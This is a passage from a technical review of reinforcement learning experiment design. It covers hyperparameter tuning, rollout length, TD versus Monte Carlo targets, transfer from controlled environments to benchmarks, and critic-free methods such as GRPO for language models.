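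This comparison favors the new procedure, because a ranking averaged over six tasks is easier to get right than a ranking on one task. The final test also used 250 runs. Patterson and colleagues acknowledge that their conclusions about single tasks were less consistent.

The single setting did reveal a weakness in DeepQ, a variant of DQN with a different error measure. DeepQ looked reliable when tuned for each task, but with one setting for all six tasks, it did worse than random play on Cliff World and Lunar Lander.

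Many researchers compromise by tuning hyperparameters on a few environments and using the resulting values on all of them. Patterson and colleagues simulated this by tuning on two of the six tasks, chosen at random. The algorithms' ranking varied enormously, even with 100 runs per setting.

Adkins and colleagues found considerable sensitivity to hyperparameters even across fairly similar tasks. They ran PPO and six variants in five simulations of moving robots, with 625 hyperparameter settings and 200 runs of each, for over 4.3 million runs in total. The variants rescaled PPO's inputs, value targets or advantages, which researchers had expected to make tuning easier. All three ways of rescaling the advantages improved the tuned score but also increased sensitivity, and in two of them sensitivity rose more than the score. The ranking of PPO and one of these three variants also depended on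 how many of the four hyperparameters were tuned separately for each robot.

In the largest recent study, *JumpStart Your Policy Learning with Lessons from 160,000 Training Runs*, Omi, Bae and colleagues (2026) trained 162,864 agents with ten offline algorithms on 114 datasets. Half of the datasets came from tasks with a fixed set of actions, including Atari games. Most combinations of algorithm and dataset got about 200 trials. Tuning changed how the algorithms ranked. For example, IQL overtook BCQ on the 49 datasets where the researchers compared their agents with the original implementations. On Atari, the best algorithm discarded the weaker recordings of play and imitated the rest.

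On the robot and movement tasks, most of the improvement came within 25 to 50 trials, but the ranking of the algorithms took longer to settle. A search can therefore find good settings for every algorithm before it shows which is best. On Atari, the ranking settled within the first 10 to 25 trials, while the scores kept rising.

Scores varied more between settings than between seeds in 92% of the combinations. This figure partly reflects how many bad settings the search included, since among the best quarter of settings the two kinds of variation were about equal. Extra seeds are therefore most useful once every algorithm has a reasonable setting. These agents never had to explore, so agents that collect their own data may need a different number of trials.

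### Mixed rollouts in *TD or Not TD*

Two versions of an algorithm can have the same name and listed settings but different code. According to the textbook, Engstrom and colleagues traced a substantial part of the apparent progress in the family of algorithms that includes PPO to details of the code. Castro gives the example of DQN, which improved significantly after a change of optimiser.

Amiranashvili and colleagues still had this problem despite using a shared framework. Mixing rollout lengths from 1 to 20, instead of using a constant 20, raises 20-step Q's score by 9 to 10 points in both mazes and in battle. Q_MC's extra horizons add 5 points in battle and almost none in the mazes.

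Q_MC's lead over 20-step Q therefore depends on which agents have their refinement:

| Refined agents | 16-kit maze | 4-kit maze | Battle |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both | −1.2 | 1.0 | 3.5 |
| Only Q_MC | 8.1 | 10.8 | 12.4 |
| Only 20-step Q | −0.1 | 0.6 | −1.5 |
| Neither | 9.2 | 10.4 | 7.4 |

In battle, a researcher who refined only one agent could have reported anything from a narrow win for TD to a clear win for Monte Carlo. Mixing the rollouts also matters more than the rollout length, which the study set out to test. In the 4-kit maze, mixing adds 9.8 points, while going from 5-step to 20-step Q adds 6.4.

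Mixing also changes the amount of bootstrapping. The agent plays 20 steps, then updates its estimates for all of them. The first state gets a 20-step target and the last gets a 1-step target, for an average of 10.5 steps. The version with constant rollouts always uses 20 real rewards, nearly twice that average, so some of its lower score may come from rollouts that are too long. Amiranashvili and colleagues found that 20 was the best length for the mixed version, but they don't report other lengths for the constant one. A constant rollout of 10 steps would be a useful test.

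Three other differences between Q_MC and 20-step Q remain:

- **Prediction heads.** A closer match for Q_MC's six heads would be a TD agent that learns several values with different discount factors, as some existing agents do.
- **The rule for choosing actions.** The hand-set weights that Q_MC gives its horizons come from Dosovitskiy and Koltun's earlier agent, which they tested in the same battle scenario, so Q_MC may have inherited a setting that already suited this task. The version with one horizon has nothing to combine, so its loss of 5 points in battle could come from the missing heads or from the simpler rule.
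- **The discount.** About 72% of the total weight in 20-step Q's return falls on rewards beyond Q_MC's longest horizon. Lowering the discount factor of 20-step Q from 0.99 to 0.979 would bring the two goals closer, because both agents would then give a reward 32 steps away half the weight of an immediate one.

The learning rate is less of a concern. Amiranashvili and colleagues report that 0.0007 gave each of the three algorithms its best results in most of the environments they tested, so using one learning rate for all three was nearly equivalent to using the best one for each.

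### Tuning along a controlled sequence

A controlled sequence usually keeps the hyperparameters fixed from level to level. If those settings suit only the base level, an algorithm can fail at the harder levels because of its tuning.

The invented scores for A and B show how large this effect can be. An experimenter who tunes only at the short delay chooses the medium learning rate for A and the high one for B:

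| Tuning | Short delay, A and B | Long delay, A and B | Interaction |
|---|---|---|---|
| At the short delay only | 65 and 85 | 60 and 25 | 55 |
| At each delay | 65 and 85 | 60 and 75 | 5 |

With fixed settings, B seems unable to handle the delay, but after retuning it stays ahead and the interaction almost disappears. B's learning rate accounted for 50 of the 55 points.

The same problem could affect the delay sequence in *TD or Not TD*. With a delay of 16 steps, the TD agents' 20-step targets credit only 4 steps per pickup, while Q_MC's credit 17. A 40-step rollout would credit 24. Amiranashvili and colleagues had found that 20 steps worked best without a delay, and they used that length at every delay. Q_MC's slower decline may therefore be partly due to its targets crediting more steps, which longer rollouts would also have done for the TD agents. Longer rollouts also make the targets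 noisier, so the TD agents might still do worse than Q_MC.

The sparsity sequence is safer in this respect, because 20 steps was the best rollout length for n-step Q with both 16 and 4 kits. But rare rewards could change the effective learning rate. The optimiser, RMSProp, divides each update by the recent size of the gradients (the signals that adjust the weights), so small gradients still produce useful steps. Amiranashvili and colleagues add a constant of 0.1 to the squared gradients when calculating this size. If rare rewards make the gradients small, the constant dominates and the steps shrink. Obando-Ceron and colleagues found it very important to retune the constant that plays the same role in Adam. Nobody has checked whether the steps shrank in this way in the mazes.

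Results may also be more sensitive to hyperparameters at harder levels in general. In *Enhancing RL Generalizability in Robotics through SHAP Analysis of Algorithms and Hyperparameters* (2026), results on a simple pendulum task stayed stable across most learning rates and discount factors, while those on the running robot HalfCheetah varied widely. If the levels of a controlled sequence behave the same way, a slightly wrong setting would do little harm at the base level and much more at the hardest one. However, the pendulum and HalfCheetah are different tasks, not levels of one task, and no published study seems to have compared fixed and retuned settings along a controlled sequence.

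Retuning at each level removes the problem but takes much more compute. Suppose a study tests five agents at five delays, with three runs per agent at each delay, and each hyperparameter search takes 25 trials. If the study tunes each agent once, it needs 200runs in total, or 12 billion steps at the run length Amiranashvili and colleagues used. If it retunes each agent at every delay, it needs 700 runs, or 42 billion steps.

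Separate tuning also brings back the bias from picking the best of many noisy results, and this bias may change from level to level. In Patterson and colleagues' simulations with ten or fewer runs per setting, the bias for DQN was several times larger with separate tuning than with one setting for all tasks. The experimenter therefore needs new runs for the final scores.

Keeping the settings fixed shows how an agent tuned for one delay performs at another. Retuning them shows how well each algorithm can learn at each delay, so retuning is needed to support a claim that Monte Carlo learning copes better with delay.

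Retuning only the settings that the factor is likely to affect would take less compute. For reward delay, these are the rollout length of the TD agents and the horizons of Q_MC. Testing four values of each at every delay, with one run per value, would take 100 runs for the five agents, plus 75 for the final scores. Plotting the fixed and retuned results together would show how much of each agent's decline came from a rollout or horizon that was too short.

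## Whether findings from controlled environments carry over

Nearly all the results on sparse, delayed and noisy rewards in *TD or Not TD* come from one maze. The experimenters chose that maze, the factors to vary and the levels to test. Another base task might have given the opposite result. Castro sees a similar risk in any suite that researchers build for reinforcement learning, and prefers Atari partly because the games' designers had no algorithm in mind.

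A benchmark average has the same problem, but it is harder to see. Suppose algorithm A beats B by 10 points on every game with quick rewards and loses by 10 points on every game with late ones. A wins by 3.3 points on average if the benchmark has 40 quick games and 20 late ones, and loses by 3.3 if those numbers are swapped. The choice of games therefore determines which algorithm wins, and the people who choose them usually don't count how many of each kind there are. Jordan and colleagues cite Balduzzi and colleagues, who showed that giving every Atari game equal weight had led to misleading claims of superhuman performance. The designer of a controlled sequence at least has to state the choice, so a critic can repeat the experiment in another maze.

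Benchmarks are no safer to generalize from than controlled environments, but that doesn't show that controlled results carry over. Whether they do depends on which part of a result people want to reuse. Scores and learning rates rarely hold on a different task, though a ranking of algorithms might. The direction of an effect, such as delay harming short rollouts most, is the most likely to carry over because it comes with a reason that researchers can check elsewhere.

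### Tuning the time step

MDP Playground has one of the clearest examples of successful transfer. In its continuous toy task, the agent moves a point towards a target, and the reward at each step is the distance gained. Rajan and colleagues trained DDPG with different time steps (how long each action lasts) and found that it performed best at an intermediate length.

One likely reason is that very short steps give an agent a short time horizon. With $\gamma=0.99$, the horizon is roughly 100 steps, which is ten seconds if a step lasts 0.1 seconds but only one second if it lasts 0.01. With very long steps, the agent can't correct its course in time. The frame skip in Atari involves the same trade-off.

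Researchers seldom tune the time step in simulated robot tasks because experts set it when building them. Rajan and colleagues tuned it on several of these tasks and improved on the default by as much as 100% in some cases. The time step mattered more on the running robot HalfCheetah than on two simpler tasks, Pusher and Reacher.

Tuning the time step was also worthwhile on the larger tasks, but the best value did not carry over, and Rajan and colleagues had to search for it again. Where the best step was longer than the default, some of the gain may simply have come from covering more simulated time in the same number of training steps.

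Rajan and colleagues expect toy tasks to be worse than complex environments at revealing small differences between algorithms. They also say that toy tasks can't be used to set hyperparameters directly for large tasks, which need bigger networks and replay buffers. In the toy task that involves moving a point, each part of the action moves it along one axis only, whereas a robot's joints affect one another. A toy task is therefore better for finding a neglected setting than for choosing between two good algorithms.

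### Two robots called Hopper

*Can we hop in general?* (Voelcker, Hussing and Eaton, 2024) tested whether results carry over between two benchmark tasks that look almost the same. In both, a simulated one-legged robot has to hop forward without falling. One is from OpenAI's Gym and the other is from the DeepMind Control Suite.

| | Gym | DeepMind Control |
|---|---|---|
| Joints the agent controls | 3 | 4 |
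| Reward | Bonuses for staying upright and for speed, minus a small penalty for effort | Between 0 and 1 per step, and 0 after a fall |
| After a fall | The episode ends | The episode continues, up to 1,000 steps |

They trained SAC and two model-based algorithms, MBPO and ALM, which also learn to predict how the environment behaves. Each result comes from 30 runs. On the Gym version, MBPO and ALM did as well as SAC or better. On the DeepMind version, SAC performed poorly and the other two earned no reward. A researcher who used only one version would therefore recommend or reject the model-based algorithms depending on which version it was.

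To look for the cause, Voelcker and colleagues changed the Gym version so that episodes continue after a fall. MBPO did much worse, but SAC and ALM scored about the same as before. The rule for ending episodes may therefore explain MBPO's failure, but it can't explain ALM's by itself. The reward and the extra joint are still possible causes, and separating their effects would take at least two more versions of the task.

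They also tested DIAYN, which learns without any task reward by looking for behaviours that a classifier can tell apart. In the original study, on the Gym version, these behaviours included hops and other movements. On the DeepMind version, the robot immediately moved into one of several distinct poses and stayed there. Poses are easy to tell apart, and without early termination the robot isn't penalised for lying on the ground. The claim that DIAYN discovers skills therefore depends partly on whether the environment uses early termination.

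All four algorithms were introduced with results on the Gym version, so their designers may have fitted them to it. Voelcker and colleagues used the published hyperparameters, but MBPO and ALM still failed after moderate retuning. Another model-based algorithm, TD-MPC2, does well on the DeepMind version, so these failures aren't evidence against model-based learning in general.

The Hopper results are a reason to distrust any single task, whether it is a maze or an established benchmark. They also show that a controlled change can help explain a disagreement between benchmarks. Altering the Gym version ruled out one simple explanation for ALM's results, which comparing the two benchmarks had not done.

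### From a combination lock to simulated robots

The 2018 study's two main findings about targets were that TD agents did best with a mixture of real rewards and value estimates, and that finite-horizon Monte Carlo did about as well as they did in the mazes. Later researchers have tested the first finding much more than the second.

In *Horizon Reduction Makes RL Scalable*, Park, Frans and colleagues (2025) used both large benchmark tasks and a controlled series of toy tasks. Each toy task is a combination lock with $H$ states in a fixed order. In each state, one of two actions moves the agent forward and the other sends it back to the start. The agent receives a reward of -1 at every step until it reaches the goal. They trained DQN from recorded data with either 1-step or 64-step targets, on locks with 256 to 4,096 states.

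A longer lock also gives the agents more to memorise, but at any given length the correct values are the same for both. The performance of 1-step DQN fell faster than the other agent's as the lock grew. Larger networks and different learning rates helped it little or not at all.

Park and colleagues also found that the agents matched their own training targets about equally well, but the 1-step agent's estimates were much further from the true values. This error grew with distance from the goal.

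*Horizon-Scalable Q-Learning* (2026) derives why this happens. Let $\epsilon_t$ be the error in the value estimate $Q_t$ at step $t$, and let $e_t$ be the mismatch between that estimate and its one-step target. Without discounting,

$$e_t=Q_t-(r_t+Q_{t+1})=\epsilon_t-\epsilon_{t+1}.$$

Over an episode of $H$ steps the intermediate errors cancel, and the final one is zero because the value at the end is known:

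$$\epsilon_0=\sum_{t=0}^{H-1}e_t.$$

The error at the start is therefore the sum of all the later mismatches. Suppose each mismatch has a standard deviation of 0.1 and is independent of the others. Over 4,096 steps, the error at the start is typically $0.1\sqrt{4096}=6.4$. With 64-step targets, only 64 mismatches add up, so the typical error is $0.1\sqrt{64}=0.8$. If every mismatch were 0.1 in the same direction, the errors would be 410 and 6.4, respectively. The training loss looks the same for both agents, so a low loss does not guarantee accurate values.

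Park and colleagues then moved to four difficult robot tasks, such as handling eight cubes or steering a humanoid through a giant maze. They used up to a billion recorded steps per environment, about a thousand times the usual amount. Making the network up to 35 times larger was not enough to master the tasks. Switching an actor-critic agent from 1-step to $n$-step targets, without changing the network, substantially improved its results on many of them.

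Results on the lock suggested that longer targets would help, but on the cube task longer targets alone were not enough. Agents made progress only with a two-part policy, in which one part picks an intermediate goal and the other picks the movements to reach it. Tests on the lock, which has two actions per state, did not show this need. No method mastered all four tasks even with a billion steps, and Park and colleagues warn that success on small datasets doesn't guarantee success on much larger ones.

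Park and colleagues' results also weaken one argument in *TD or Not TD*. Amiranashvili and colleagues found that 20-step agents beat 5-step agents in every 3D scenario they tested, and took this as support for the idea that real returns train vision better. But longer targets still helped when Park and colleagues removed images from their robot tasks, so better vision training isn't needed to explain the advantage of longer rollouts.

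### The cost of very long rollouts

Lengthening the targets helps only up to a point. *Variance-Averse n-Step Offline Reinforcement Learning for Sparse Long-Horizon Environments* (2026) tested rollout lengths such as 1, 4, 8 and 16 on recorded data. On long tasks, performance rose with length at first, but too large a value could make training unstable. Amiranashvili and colleagues found the same pattern in their mazes, with a different kind of algorithm and different tasks. Both papers attribute the harm from excessive length to the variance of long sums of rewards.

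*Long-Horizon Q-Learning* (2026) describes another cause, which affects agents that learn from old experience. A multi-step target includes the rewards that an earlier policy earned over several steps, even if the current policy would have acted differently. According to *Horizon-Scalable Q-Learning*, the resulting bias can approach $H$ times the average loss per recorded action. If recorded actions are worse than the current policy's by 0.01 on average, the bias over 4,096 steps can approach 41, compared with 6.4 from random mismatches. This bias did not appear in the lock because Park and colleagues chose data for which the correct values were the same with 1-step and 64-step targets.

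Variance is a better explanation than old experience for the decline in the 2018 mazes, as is the smaller number of updates that long rollouts probably allowed. Old experience is an unlikely cause because A3C, which learns from experience collected by its current policy, also got worse there with very long rollouts.

*SACn* (2025) cites a finding that averaging targets of several lengths reduces their variance further. This may partly explain why mixed rollouts added about 10 points to 20-step Q in the mazes. The match isn't exact, since 20-step Q uses different lengths for different states rather than averaging several targets for the same state.

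*Reinforcement Learning in Super Mario Bros* (2026) supports Monte Carlo more directly. It compares Monte Carlo, which updates from complete episodes, with Q-learning, SARSA and DQN, which all bootstrap, on versions of the game's first level. On a version without enemies, Monte Carlo and SARSA both needed about 1,550 episodes to reach 80%, and Q-learning needed about 2,120. When the level had enemies, Q-learning fell from 98.9% to 86.5% and SARSA reached 84.4%, while Monte Carlo reached 94.9%. Enemies add danger, randomness and new things to recognise, so the comparison doesn't show which of these favoured Monte Carlo. But it does show that Monte Carlo can outperform bootstrapping methods, at least on one short level.

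None of these studies tested a finite-horizon agent like Q_MC, so the evidence for its tie with 20-step Q in the sparse mazes, its slower decline under delay and its lead with 90 sets of textures still comes from the 2018 experiments.

### Language models without a value function

Monte Carlo returns have also become common in training language models. Here the state is the prompt plus the text so far, and an action adds the next token (a word or part of a word). The reward usually comes once the answer is complete. PPO trains a critic for this task, and *A Technical Survey of Reinforcement Learning Techniques for Large Language Models* (2025) notes that the critic is often as large as the model that writes the answers.

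GRPO (group relative policy optimisation) saves this memory by dropping the critic. It samples several answers to the same prompt and compares their rewards. The advantage of answer $i$ is

$$A_i=\frac{R_i-\mu}{\sigma},$$

where $\mu$ and $\sigma$ are the mean and standard deviation of the group's rewards. If two of eight answers are correct and earn 1, and the others earn 0, then $\mu=0.25$ and $\sigma=0.43$. Each correct answer gets an advantage of 1.73 and each wrong one gets −0.58. Every token in an answer has the same advantage, including any sensible steps in a wrong answer.

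GRPO's popularity may look like a victory for Monte Carlo over TD, but an algorithm can stop bootstrapping without giving up its critic. PPO usually computes the advantage as a weighted sum of one-step TD errors:

$$\hat A_t=\sum_{l\ge0}(\gamma\lambda)^l\,\delta_{t+l},\qquad \delta_t=r_t+\gamma V(s_{t+1})-V(s_t).$$

Only the first TD error remains when $\lambda=0$, while at $\lambda=1$ the intermediate value estimates cancel and leave $G_t^\gamma-V(s_t)$, the real return minus the critic's prediction. *Comparative Analysis and Parametric Tuning of PPO, GRPO, and DAPO* (2025) describes both cases. *Uncalibrated Reasoning* (2025) compares GRPO with an unbiased version of PPO's estimate, which corresponds to $\lambda=1$. Both algorithms then compute advantages from real returns, so the comparison tests the choice of what to subtract from the return.

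*Learning Without Critics?* (de Oliveira, Frujeri and colleagues, 2025) tested GRPO and other critic-free methods on five classic control tasks. Each agent trained for a million steps, with ten runs per setting. PPO, which uses a critic, clearly outperformed the critic-free methods on every task except CartPole, where the agent balances a pole for a short time. On CartPole, PPO often reached the maximum score and then collapsed, which more tuning might have prevented.

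The agents used the same networks and learning rates but made different numbers of updates. PPO updated after 128 steps in each of eight parallel environments, whereas the critic-free agents updated only after complete episodes. An episode of HalfCheetah lasts 1,000 steps, so PPO made about 977 rounds of updates and the critic-free agents made 125. This difference could account for much of the gap.

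de Oliveira and colleagues also kept PPO's critic and lengthened its rollouts to whole episodes. This improved CartPole, hurt Acrobot and ruined HalfCheetah. The result resembles the 2018 finding that whole-episode rollouts do badly on longer tasks, although the number of updates changed here too. GRPO failed on HalfCheetah without discounting but made progress with $\gamma=0.9$. That also fits the earlier evidence that Monte Carlo works better when distant rewards count for little.

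One proposed explanation for GRPO's failure on HalfCheetah is the lack of early termination, since it was the only one of the five tasks whose episodes never end before the time limit. HalfCheetah differs from the other tasks in many ways, so the cause is uncertain. But the rule for ending episodes also affected MBPO and DIAYN on Hopper, and Q_MC in the maze with a one-kit limit. Adding early termination to HalfCheetah would be a simple way to test the explanation.

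These settings are only partly comparable:

| | Kit mazes | Classic control | Language models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Network at the start | Untrained | Untrained | Already trained on text |
| Rewards | During the episode | Depends on the task | Usually at the end |
| Repeated attempts from one starting point | No | No | Yes |
| Reach of the Monte Carlo return | Up to 32 steps | Whole episode | Whole answer |

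A language model can already interpret the prompt before reinforcement learning begins, so its success with Monte Carlo returns is no evidence that they train perception well. Sampling several answers to one prompt also removes the variation between easy and hard prompts, which makes the returns easier to compare. In the control tasks, GRPO had to compare episodes that might have started in different states. Groups of eight did better there than larger groups, and de Oliveira and colleagues suspect that mixing unrelated episodes was the reason.

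Rewards come late in language tasks, and Q_MC did worst when rewards came late. However, its program probably discarded most of the targets that contained the late reward. GRPO keeps the final reward and applies it to the whole answer. Its success supports the view that late rewards are not a problem for Monte Carlo learning in principle.

### What benchmarks are for

Jordan and colleagues want researchers to explain an algorithm with scientific tests first and then use benchmarks as "sanity or scaling checks". The standards for these checks can be looser because the claims are weaker, but researchers should report failures as well as successes. Park and colleagues roughly followed this approach, using the lock to test an explanation and the robots to see how widely it applied. The Hopper study shows the risk of relying on a single check, because MBPO and ALM would have passed on one version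 of Hopper and failed on the other.

Jordan and colleagues suggest a way to make a controlled comparison on a large task when researchers can do only one training run. The researchers would pause the run, try a different method for a short time, measure the effect, and return to the saved state. This would measure only short-term effects.

Castro thinks the ALE is still useful, even though many researchers consider it saturated, provided that they use it to understand algorithms rather than rank them. Castro recommends checking which individual games improved, whether they have something in common, whether the same games stood out in earlier work, and whether the pattern holds when the hyperparameters change.

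These questions are useful for generating hypotheses but less useful for testing them. Several things could explain Monte Carlo's lead on Seaquest, and adding more games also adds more chance results. Castro also values extensions of the ALE that keep the familiar games, such as one that replaces the joystick's fixed positions with continuous movements. Researchers can use an extension like this to test a hypothesis because the emulator stays the same.

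The ALE's games were designed independently of reinforcement learning research, which is an advantage. But researchers have spent more than a decade adjusting algorithms to those games, so an algorithm can still be tailored to its benchmark, as may have happened with Gym's Hopper.

Osband and colleagues present bsuite as a complement to large challenges. In their example, a team adds a better exploration method to a large agent and the score doesn't improve. Either the new method doesn't work, or exploration wasn't what limited the score. An exploration test that takes little compute can help the team tell which is true without another compute-heavy run.

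This diagnosis is reliable only if the small and large agents are alike in the relevant respects. In the memory test, the recurrent agent's limit of 30 steps came from a training setting that the team might change for the large task, so the limit might not carry over. The diagnosis is more reliable when both agents share the faulty part. For example, Rajan and colleagues found a broken Rainbow component in a toy task and then confirmed the fault on more complex environments.
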